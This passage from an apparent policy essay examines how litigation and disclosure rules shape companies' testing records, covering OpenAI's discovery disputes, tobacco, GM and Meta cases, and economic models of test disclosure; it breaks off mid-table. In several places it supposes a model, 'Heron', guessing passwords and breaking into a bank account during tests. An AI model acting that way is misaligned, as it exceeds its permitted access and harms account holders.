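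District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled him in August. She found that the authors' lawyers had written the prompts, which therefore revealed the lawyers' "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT", according to eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024). The prompts were therefore opinion work product, which has much stronger protection, and including some examples in the complaint did not waive protection for the rest.

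Her reasoning applies better to the prompts than to the outputs. A list of prompts can reveal a lawyer's theory of the case, but a count of how many the model failed would reveal much less. The ruling did little harm to OpenAI because the company could test its own model as often as it liked. A plaintiff who wants to know how an unreleased checkpoint behaved cannot run those tests.

*Tremblay* also does not protect most of a developer's own tests, because engineers who write prompts to improve a product are not preparing for litigation. But if a developer had its lawyers write the prompts for a study of legal risk, it could use the same argument to withhold the failures. OpenAI was still seeking other people's test records in March 2026, when it asked a New York court for the prompts behind examples in The New York Times' complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts,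 Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

### The ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on its articles and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other publishers joined the litigation. The plaintiffs wanted logs of ChatGPT's conversations with users to find out how often it reproduced their work, but OpenAI was deleting some of the logs.

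In January 2025 Judge Wang refused to order OpenAI to save everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

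The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions and most business use of OpenAI's programming interface. It did not cover Enterprise, Edu, or business customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) called the order an overreach that conflicted with the company's promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. OpenAI kept the saved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

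OpenAI's privacy objection was serious, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and millions of users with no part in the lawsuit could no longer permanently delete such chats. But in June, Judge Stein refused to overturn the preservation order. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users were deleting chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). If so, the remaining chats might show less copying than had actually occurred.

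The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep saving chats from accounts connected with websites the publishers had listed.

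A separate dispute concerned older chats. The publishers had asked for 120 million and agreed to start with 20 million, the number OpenAI had offered. OpenAI then proposed to search that sample and produce only the chats that involved the publishers' work. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample. One reason was that chats without any of the publishers' content could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). A full sample also lets both sides calculate how common a given kind of chat is.

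Wang relied on three safeguards for users: the sample was a small fraction of the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the lawyers could use it. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, according to Anderson Kill. It therefore contains none of the chats that OpenAI had to save between May and September 2025. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

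OpenAI's first version of the sample had 19 billion redactions, or more than a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it unusable. The publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026), included this among many complaints in a July motion for sanctions. They also allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May order, including some already chosen for the sample, and so had to replace about 5% of it. If users who deleted their chats had used ChatGPT differently from other people, the replacements could bias the sample.

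The motion also concerns OpenAI's internal testing. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not readily search its data for their articles, although it had already done so in a set of evaluations called Project Giraffe. OpenAI had made a de-identified dataset of 78 million ChatGPT conversations, which the News Plaintiffs say it could search. OpenAI has answered that the 78 million came from the same body of conversations as the 20 million and were not a new source.

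The publishers saw the name "Giraffe" in a list of search terms in June 2024 but did not get detailed testimony about the project until almost two years later. Wang found that the employee OpenAI chose to testify for it had not prepared properly for his deposition, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). The employee answered questions again in April 2026, six weeks after the main period for gathering evidence had ended. The publishers also asked for any similar evaluations OpenAI had run since they sued, or at least a list of those it considered privileged. Wang denied the request but left them free to ask again.

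The News Plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, to find that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their work, and to tell the jury about the deletions. They base part of the motion on Rule 37(e) and part on a separate rule about disobeying court orders, which doesn't require proof that OpenAI intended to deprive them of evidence. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (World IP Review, *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*). In its formal response on 14 August, OpenAI said the plaintiffs had mischaracterised events and were attacking routine practices in a heavily contested case (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

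## Tobacco, General Motors and Meta: how liability shaped what was written down

Lawsuits over AI test records are recent, and most are unfinished. Cigarette companies, General Motors and Meta have spent longer in court over their internal research. Documents from those cases show how fear of liability can change research long before a judge asks for it. Some of what the companies did was fraud and some was ordinary legal caution, and the two can look alike to outsiders.

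### Tobacco

In 1999 the US government sued the main American cigarette companies for racketeering. Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against most of them in August 2006 (*U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, 2006). She found that over about fifty years various companies "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents, in order to protect themselves from lawsuits and avoid regulation (finding 4034, quoted in the blog post *dojs rico win against tobacco*, 2009). But she found no proof of the government's allegation that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

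Lawsuits in the 1990s had already forced the industry to release millions of pages of its own documents, which show several distinct techniques.

Tobacco companies funded outside scientists through the Council for Tobacco Research, which they presented as independent. The council had a board of scientific advisers, but industry lawyers selected a separate group of "special projects". In 1978 an executive at Lorillard, one of the companies, complained that the industry had again "abdicated" the direction of its research to lawyers. Lawyers also vetted results. In the early 1970s Freddy Homburger, whose laboratory the council funded, found cancer of the larynx in hamsters that had breathed cigarette smoke. He later testified that a council official and a lawyer had pressed him not to call it cancer.

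Philip Morris moved sensitive work abroad. In 1970 its head of research recommended buying INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne, because the company could do things there that it was "reluctant to do in this country". Philip Morris bought it the next year. Independent researchers later read INBIFO's unpublished reports and learned that the laboratory had tested sidestream smoke, which comes off the burning end of a cigarette. In rats, this smoke was more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. A record duty that applied only to laboratories in the United States would not have covered these experiments.

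Some staff also planned to move or destroy documents. In a handwritten note about dealing with the Cologne laboratory, Thomas Osdene, a senior scientist at Philip Morris, wrote that all documents should be shipped to Cologne and important letters sent to his home, where he would act on them and destroy them. In 1985 a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette company, proposed removing certain biological studies from the research files and perhaps sending them to the company's British parent. He suggested telling staff that the removal was meant to clear out "deadwood", and that nobody in the department should make notes or lists.

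Finally, companies stopped projects that produced unwelcome results. Philip Morris hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble in 1980 to study nicotine's effects on the brain. He and Paul Mele found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, which is one sign that a drug may be addictive. The company made them withdraw a paper that a journal had accepted, and in 1984 it closed their laboratory. DeNoble told Congress about this in 1994.

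A lost document can be replaced if someone has a copy, but nobody can recover the experiments that DeNoble and Mele would have run after 1984 if their laboratory had stayed open.

### General Motors

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several similar cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

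GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team conducted more than 350 interviews and reviewed over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. Some employees said they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to. The investigators never found an order banning notes, so the belief may have spread without one, but it had much the same effect. Problems passed through many committees, and Valukas often could not determine who had made a decision, or whether anyone had.

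The evidence about wording is more direct. In May 2014 GM signed a consent order with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, and paid $35 million for reporting the defect late. Material released with the order included a 2008 GM training presentation that listed 69 words and phrases to avoid. GM suggested writing that a part "does not perform to design" instead of calling it defective. The list included lurid terms such as "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus", but also words that safety engineers need, such as "defect" and "safety". David Friedman, the regulator's acting head, objected that engineers and investigators need such words to warn their superiors clearly.

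There is an innocent reason for this sort of training. The presentation told employees to record facts and engineering judgements and to leave out speculation and emotional language. "Deathtrap" doesn't identify what is wrong with a car, whereas "the switch turns under less force than the specification requires" gives an engineer something to measure. An early guess can also mislead people who find it years later and assume the company had accepted it. Some of the presentation's advice would fit in a good writing course, but such a course would not tell engineers to avoid "defect" when a part is defective.

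Wording contributed to the delay. From the first complaints, GM staff classed the stalling as a "customer convenience" issue, according to the ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*. This let them weigh the cost of a fix, whereas they were supposed to fix a safety defect whatever it cost. When GM sent dealers a bulletin about the switch in 2005, it left out the word "stall". The employee who drafted the bulletin told Valukas's team that "stall" was a "hot" word that might suggest the cars needed a recall. A mechanic whose customer complained of stalling was therefore less likely to connect the complaint with the bulletin.

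However, the 2008 training can't explain GM's mistakes in 2005, and other failures probably mattered more. Many engineers did not understand that turning the switch also disabled the airbags. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that they were slow to connect the stalling crashes with the switch. In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number. Investigators later saw fewer airbag failures in newer cars than in older ones, but the parts list did not show that the switch had changed. According to a statement on the investigation published by the Senate Commerce Committee, they found out in 2013, when an expert hired by a plaintiff's lawyer took switches apart and compared them. GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

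That part number was missing from an ordinary technical record, and its omission may have done more harm than all the missing meeting notes. GM also failed to use records it had. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash suggested that the switch's position had kept the airbags from inflating. GM had his report in its files, but the engineers looking into the problem did not use it for years.

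The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to Valukas that his report "amounts to a corporate defense" and left out documents in which senior managers treated stalling as a safety defect. If the group is right, some of GM's confusion was less innocent than he thought. ACC Docket, a journal for in-house lawyers, questioned whether he was fair to GM's legal department, including in his charge that it had missed a pattern in lawsuits about the switch.

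### Project Mercury

In 2020 scientists at Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happened to people who stopped using Facebook. According to internal documents quoted in a court filing by school districts suing Meta, people who stopped for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison". Meta then called off further work and did not publish the result, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

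The filing alleges that Meta dismissed the result internally, saying participants had been influenced by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee disagreed and wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another reportedly worried that keeping quiet would resemble what tobacco companies had done. The school districts chose these messages from a much larger set to support their case.

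Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", Fast Company reported. This is a weakness, because people know whether they have stopped using Facebook, whereas a drug trial can use a placebo to keep participants from knowing whether they have taken the drug. People who expect to feel better without Facebook may say that they do.

The objection explains why Meta might have doubted the result, but not why the company stopped investigating. For example, researchers could have asked participants about their expectations beforehand and checked whether only those who expected an improvement reported one. It would also help to know when staff first raised the problem. Meta's explanation would be much more convincing if they had written before the study that expectations might make the result useless than if they thought of it after seeing the result.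 The Heron team's complaint about its simulated audience raises the same doubt.

### What Meta's lawyers told researchers

The best evidence of lawyers' influence comes from a lawsuit that the District of Columbia brought against Meta in 2023. Meta handed over four documents from November 2022 to July 2023 and later tried to take them back as privileged. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams refused to allow this. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes messages in which Meta's researchers pass on or discuss lawyers' advice:

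| Documents | Subject of the lawyers' advice |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Removing parts of research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them |
| 3 | Blocking or redesigning research on harm to teenagers' mental health, because of the risk in lawsuits |
| 4 | A presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content |

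The judge noted that the lawyers had used words such as "remove", "block" and "limit". She applied the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not protect advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime, fraud or, in the District, some other serious misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed its lawyers' advice in order to obscure its liability, but expressly left open whether it had done so, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) pointed out. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

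*Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026 and accused Meta of "sleight of hand" in describing the documents. Within two weeks, two California courts had reached the opposite conclusion about the same four documents. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider. It found no "irreversible or unreviewable alteration of evidence", because the versions from before and after the advice both survived. The state court ruled that privilege covers advice about the direction of future research and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

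The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also defends the advice as routine. Lawyers often tell employees not to present one person's speculation as the company's conclusion, and the Chamber argues that Williams's reasoning could strip such advice of privilege. In July 2026, the District's highest court declined to overturn her order because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the Chamber. That test is hard to meet, so the decision does not fully endorse her reasoning.

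The California courts had a good answer to the question before them, whether evidence had been lost. An earlier draft in Meta's files is enough for a plaintiff who obtains it, but it is less useful to an executive who decides whether to change a product after seeing only the revised presentation. If lawyers block a study before it starts, there is no earlier draft to find.

Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, made more serious accusations in September 2025. They told a Senate committee that the company's lawyers had screened, edited or blocked research into children's use of its virtual reality products. Sattizahn said managers had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a German teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother. Meta called the accusations a false narrative built from selected examples. It said it had approved nearly 180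 studies related to virtual reality since 2022, including some on young people's safety, and that privacy rules require companies to delete data collected without a parent's consent from children under 13.

Privacy law could well justify deleting the recording, but it would not necessarily prevent Meta from keeping an anonymous note that a participant had reported such an incident. That note would preserve the information that matters most for safety.

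### The trials of 2026

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times, and set a penalty of $5,000 per violation, $375 million in total. The state had argued that Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety contradicted internal research, much of which it kept secret, according to MLex. The next day a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict and said it would also appeal in New Mexico. It maintains that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

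The New Mexico case then went to Judge Bryan Biedscheid without a jury. His 6 August decision, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026), makes much fuller findings about what Meta knew. He found that Meta had knowingly designed its apps to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers, and had not adequately told users about the risks. He also accepted that the apps provide a valuable service and that other companies share responsibility for the harm.

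Biedscheid relied on informal records as well as large studies. One was an internal test from June 2019 in which teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who try to win children's trust in order to abuse them. Another was a chat from October 2020 in which an employee blamed a single recommendation feature for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. Meta published regular reports on how often content broke its rules, but the judge found that they did not sufficiently disclose the risks. An expert had testified that the reports measured Meta's ability to detect problems, which may differ greatly from how often users experienced those problems.

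A federal trial of four states' claims against Meta began in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, was among the first witnesses. He testified that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of measures to protect children, according to *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (Ruwitch, 2026). On 26 August, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. About $5 billion of that depends on whether its competitors accept similar terms, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

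Under the settlement, an independent auditor can see Meta's raw data, internal documents and communications to check that the company is keeping its promises. The auditor can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general, which gives the states a right to information without another lawsuit. The auditor's reports will apparently stay confidential, and the public may never see the data.

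In a Tennessee trial, a senior Meta data analyst defended keeping user research private. He told the jury he had learned from a famous leak that such work could be "misinterpreted and misrepresented" by outsiders, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The concern is reasonable, since a slide written for colleagues often leaves out context they already know. But it is a much stronger argument against automatic publication than against showing the full research to a regulator who can ask for the context.

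The findings against Meta are narrower than the allegations. One judge found that Meta did not adequately disclose known risks, and another found probable cause to believe that it followed improper legal advice. The two juries' verdicts, on unfair practices and negligence, do not establish why Meta ended Project Mercury, and Sattizahn's account of the deleted interview remains an allegation.

### Where the information was lost

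Information about a danger can disappear at five stages. The cases of the three industries fall at different ones, and each stage calls for a different duty:

| Stage | Example | Record duty that would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Never sought | The nicotine experiments Philip Morris prevented by closing DeNoble's laboratory | None |
| Never written | Discussions at GM's safety meetings | Capture |
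| Written but privileged | Legal advice to Meta's researchers, under the California rulings | Capture and retention preserve it, but disclosure on demand normally stops at privilege |
| Kept but hidden | INBIFO's studies of sidestream smoke | Reporting, or disclosure on demand if someone knows to ask |
| Destroyed | The letters Osdene said he would destroy | Retention |

Only a duty to test, such as the European Code of Practice's requirement for open-ended testing, can produce results from experiments that companies would otherwise not run. Record duties can still expose a decision to stop testing. If a company must log every test series it starts, an outsider can see that one ended after its first alarming result and ask why.

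A duty to capture is also easy to satisfy badly. GM's engineers could have taken full minutes and still called the stalling an inconvenience. Saved transcripts avoid part of this problem. If Heron guesses three passwords, the transcript contains the guesses even if the researcher's summary mentions only "unexpected login behaviour". But the researcher's opinion that the guesses are dangerous, and her manager's reason for ignoring it, will be recorded only if they are willing to write them down.

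Since privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, a law could require a developer to report that its model helped a tester make a weapon, even if the first account of the test was in a letter to a lawyer.

Most of what is known about concealed results concerns the fourth stage, as with DuPont's blood tests of pregnant workers, perhaps because surviving records are much easier to discover. Outsiders know about the instruction to destroy letters from Cologne only because Osdene's note survived. Some of Brown & Williamson's papers first became public because a paralegal secretly copied them.

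Suppose, for example, that 100 companies find a serious danger and conceal it. Half keep a record, and the other half never write anything down. If outsiders eventually catch half of the first group and one in 25 of the second, they will know of 25 companies that kept records and two that didn't. Anyone who studied only the known cases would think that 93% of such companies kept records, when the true figure was 50%. Losses at the first two stages are therefore probably more common than the known cases suggest, and rules about retention and disclosure would not prevent them.

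Lawsuits also overrepresent bad conduct. Plaintiffs search millions of documents for the few that look worst, and a company that found a danger, wrote it down and promptly fixed it is unlikely to end up in court. The known cases show that companies have lost or hidden information at each of these stages, but not how often ordinary companies do so.

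## Whether disclosure duties discourage testing

The main objection to recording exploratory tests is that companies would run fewer experiments, as Philip Morris did when it closed DeNoble's laboratory. A company that must keep bad results, and perhaps hand them over, has a reason not to look for them.

### When a company would stop testing

Suppose Heron's developer is deciding whether to run one more test before release. The developer thinks Heron has a certain defect with probability *p*. If it ships the defect unnoticed, it expects to lose *L* through lawsuits, lost customers and emergency repairs. If it finds the defect first, it pays only *F* to fix it. The test costs *c*. A recorded bad result also adds an exposure *D*, the harm the company expects if a court, regulator or journalist sees the record.

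Without the test, the company's expected cost is *pL*. With the test, it is *c* + *p*(*F* + *D*). The company therefore tests if *p*(*L* − *F* − *D*) > *c*. The table uses *p* = 0.1, *L* = 50, *F* = 10 and *c* = 1.

| Situation | Expected benefit of testing | Cost of the test | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad result adds no exposure (*D* = 0) | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | 1 | Yes |
| A bad result adds a large exposure (*D* = 35) | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 1 | No |
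| The same exposure, plus an expected penalty of 1 for not testing | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 1 | Yes |

With these numbers and no penalty, the company stops testing once *D* rises above 30. But *D* depends on the chance that anyone outside the company sees the record. If a bad result would cost the company 35 once public, but had a one in five chance of becoming public, *D* would be 7 and the benefit of testing would be 3.3. A duty to capture and retain results should therefore discourage testing much less than a duty to publish them.

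*D* also depends on what the company does next. If it finds the defect before release and fixes it, no customer has been hurt and the record mostly shows that the company was careful. The record is much more dangerous to the company if it releases the model without fixing the defect, or if an older model already on sale has the same defect.

A penalty for not testing can make a company test, but not necessarily well. Suppose a cheap test costs 0.1, finds the defect one time in ten and still satisfies the rule. With *D* at 35, the company is 0.5 better off running the thorough test than not testing, but 0.95 better off running the cheap one, so it chooses the cheap one. With no exposure, it would choose the thorough test, which would leave it 4 better off, compared with 1.3 for the cheap one.

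The calculation leaves out other reasons to test. Researchers may test because they would feel responsible if somebody got hurt, and tests help a company build a better product even when they find no defect. Avoiding records also doesn't remove all the exposure, since employees can leak what they remember and other people may find the defect themselves.

### What buyers make of silence

Economists have studied a similar decision for ordinary products, where a company loses sales if buyers learn of a bad test result. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, consider a seller who can test at no cost. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers don't believe a seller who claims not to have tested. They assume the seller is hiding a bad result, so the seller may as well test and publish. If the law requires sellers to disclose whatever they know, buyers can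 infer that a silent seller hasn't tested, and a seller may then prefer not to test.

This argument works only if buyers are suspicious and know that the test is cheap. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell 2010), testing costs some companies more than others. Buyers can't tell whether a silent company has a bad result or none at all, so companies with bad results can hide among those that never tested.

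In an example based on their formulas, nobody would pay more than 10 for a product, demand falls steadily as the price rises, and production costs nothing. Buyers subtract the harm they expect from what they are willing to pay, so the company's maximum profit is (10 − expected harm)² ÷ 4. The harm is equally likely to be 0 or 4. Half of all companies test when disclosure is voluntary.

| What buyers see | Harm they expect | Company's profit |
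|---|---|---|
| A good result | 0 | 25 |
| A bad result | 4 | 9 |
| No result, when disclosure is mandatory | 2 | 16 |
| No result, when disclosure is voluntary | 2.7 | 13.4 |

Under mandatory disclosure, a company that tests earns either 25 or 9, an average of 17, which is only 1 more than it earns without testing. Under voluntary disclosure, it earns 25 if it publishes a good result and 13.4 if it hides a bad one, the same as an untested company. Its average is then 19.2, which is 5.8 more than it earns without testing. A company whose test costs between 1 and 5.8 will therefore run it only if it may hide a bad result.

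More testing isn't always better, though. In this example the information is worth at most 2 to society, so mandatory disclosure produces too little testing and voluntary disclosure too much. An earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994), concluded that voluntary disclosure encourages too much investigation and that sellers should have to disclose. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat 2017) found that this argument depends on buyer and seller starting out equally well informed. If the seller already knows more, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome. An AI developer almost always knows more about its model than its customers do.

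Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition for telling which. Voluntary disclosure has an advantage in their analysis because it leads some companies to test that otherwise would not, and those that learn their product is safe tell buyers. The analysis assumes that companies never use a bad result to repair the product. Heron's developer could make such a repair privately, which is a further benefit of testing that the comparison leaves out.

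Liability changes the result in some cases. If companies must pay for all the harm they cause, even when they were careful, buyers know they will be compensated and don't care about the risk, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. If companies pay only when they were careless, they take enough care to avoid liability, and the earlier results still hold. Full compensation is a strong assumption for AI, since some victims can't prove what harmed them.

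Mandatory disclosure also works in this analysis only because the government has some chance of finding out whether a company tested. Polinsky and Shavell justify this assumption by pointing to the state's power to compel testimony and documents. Those powers may produce very little evidence of a test that consisted of a forty-prompt script nobody saved.

How suspicious people are of silence is an empirical question. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, in which people with private information disclosed it when favourable and withheld it when not. How much they withheld was closely related to their beliefs about the recipients. If the public is too trusting, a company loses less by staying silent than Matthews and Postlewaite assume.

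Developers can also publish a true result chosen from many. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment where one person tried to influence another by choosing verifiable evidence from a larger pool. The results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions.

### When hidden tests can help a regulator

Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, concludes that even a regulator can sometimes be better off if a company may test in secret. Her analysis concerns a product already on sale, a company that can test it at no cost, and a regulator that demands more safety than the company does.

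In a simplified version with a single test, suppose 75 of 100 products are safe and 25 are dangerous, but nobody knows which. Testing all of them would prove 60 safe and 10 dangerous. The other 30 would get an unclear result, and half of those are dangerous. The regulator withdraws any product with less than a 60% chance of being safe, so it would withdraw all 30 products with unclear results. Each company owns one product and has its own standard, which is lower than the regulator's.

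| Company would keep selling unless the chance of safety fell below | Regulator sees every test | Company may hide tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | The company doesn't test, and all 25 dangerous products stay on sale | The company tests and withdraws the 10 it proves dangerous, so 15 stay on sale |
| 45% | The company tests, and no dangerous product stays on sale, though the regulator also withdraws 15 safe ones | The company tests but hides unclear results, so 15 dangerous products stay on sale |

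A company with the 20% standard would like to know if its product is one of the 10. But if the regulator is watching, the company loses a product it still wants to sell when the result is unclear, so it prefers not to test. Testing in secret removes that risk. A company with the 45% standard is worried enough about safety to test whether or not the regulator is watching, so secrecy only lets it hide unclear results.

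This argument assumes that the company wants to withdraw a product it knows to be dangerous. If the company cares only about sales, secrecy doesn't help the regulator. The argument also assumes that the regulator is inclined to leave the product on sale. A company that needed good results to get a product approved would have a reason to test in the open. Most AI developers can release a model without a regulator's approval, so in this respect they resemble Herresthal's company more than a drug maker seeking approval.

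Herresthal also considers a regulator that only sometimes sees the findings. In the example, a company with the 20% standard values withdrawing a dangerous product a quarter as much as keeping a safe one. It would still test if the regulator had up to about a 22% chance of seeing the result. Occasional checks can therefore catch some hidden results without stopping the tests, but the right frequency depends on how much the company's and the regulator's standards differ, which the regulator may not know.

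Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, analyse trials of drugs, mostly ones already on the market. They distinguish a registry, which lists trials, from a database, which publishes their results. In their analysis, a company can hide a trial but can't forge its results. Companies do hide trials in practice. The paper cites a study of antidepressants which found that companies had published 36 of the 37 trials that the FDA considered positive, but only 3 of the 36 that it considered negative or questionable.

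They find that a compulsory registry combined with a database can reveal every trial and its result, but companies then run fewer trials. If doctors understand companies' incentives well, a voluntary database without a registry does better. Without a registry, doctors take a missing result as a sign of a failed trial. A company that ran no trial then looks as bad as one whose trial failed, which gives it a strong reason to run one. A compulsory registry removes this pressure by proving that the company did not run a trial.

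Doctors who can't make this inference face a tradeoff between more trials with selective results and fewer trials with complete ones. Dahm and colleagues give qualified support to complete results, because the extra information covers drugs that society knows less about. AI users are probably more like these doctors, because few could guess which exploratory tests Heron's developer should have run, so they wouldn't notice a missing result.

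### How liability can reward ignorance

Companies may avoid testing even without a disclosure duty. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that US injury law rewards chemical makers for not testing their products. At the time, more than 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research.

People who sue a manufacturer over cancer that developed decades after exposure to its chemical must produce scientific evidence that the chemical can cause their illness. They can rarely afford the research, and the manufacturer has little reason to do it. If nobody does, the case usually fails, and Wagner calls the manufacturer's resulting protection "immunity for ignorance". A manufacturer that does test may produce the evidence the plaintiffs need, which she calls a "penalty for knowledge". Some courts excuse a company whose research was as good as the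 science of the time allowed, but if a judge or jury decides that the testing fell slightly short, the company loses this defence and the plaintiffs can use its bad results.

In the earlier calculation, this amounts to a low *L*. If the company expects an unnoticed defect to cost it only 15 instead of 50, the benefit of testing is 0.1 × (15 − 10) = 0.5. That is less than the cost of the test even though *D* is zero, so protecting the company's records would not persuade it to test.

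Wagner does not want courts to blame companies for everything science doesn't know. She separates questions that no feasible experiment could answer from those that ordinary testing would settle. Her proposal has two main parts:

- If a manufacturer has not done basic testing, courts presume that its product caused a plaintiff's harm. The plaintiff must still show exposure and a serious illness that the product might plausibly have caused. The manufacturer then has to prove otherwise.
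- If a manufacturer has done comprehensive testing, found a low risk and made the results public, it is immune from suit even if later research proves the product harmful.

The presumption raises *L* for companies that don't test, while the immunity makes thorough research safer for those that do. Wagner would start with one or two short laboratory studies as the minimum, and give companies five to ten years' notice. She acknowledges that a company whose basic test gives a worrying result has met the minimum, and may do best by stopping there instead of going on to thorough research. Heron's developer could likewise run a required password test, get three guesses and investigate no further.

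Courts sometimes refuse to let companies benefit from missing evidence. In *Elam v. Alcolac*, a Missouri court upheld a verdict against a chemical plant despite large gaps in the proof of causation, because the plant had failed to monitor its toxic releases. Wagner also reports that two thirds of the verdicts won by women with breast implants included punitive damages, and she suspects that juries were punishing manufacturers for not testing. A company that chooses not to look for harm may therefore be taking a bigger risk than the formal rules suggest.

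Wagner (2004) extended the argument to regulation, since companies that reveal a danger can be penalised with heavier regulation. Other proposals would have courts act before anyone proves an injury. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* proposes treating the failure to test as a public nuisance, so that a court could order the tests. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that courts should make companies investigate widespread harms they have deliberately avoided learning about.

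Her argument applies to some AI risks better than others. She excludes most immediate injuries, because their cause is easier to prove. If Heron breaks into a bank account, the bank may be able to identify it from its own logs, without the developer's tests. If months of conversation with Heron make some users more depressed, those users have the same difficulty proving the cause as people exposed to an untested chemical, and the developer may benefit from never having studied the effect.

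### What happened after companies had to report failures

The best evidence on disclosure comes from drug trials. Since 2017, a US rule has strengthened the requirement to publish trial results. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, compares what companies did before and after the rule.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
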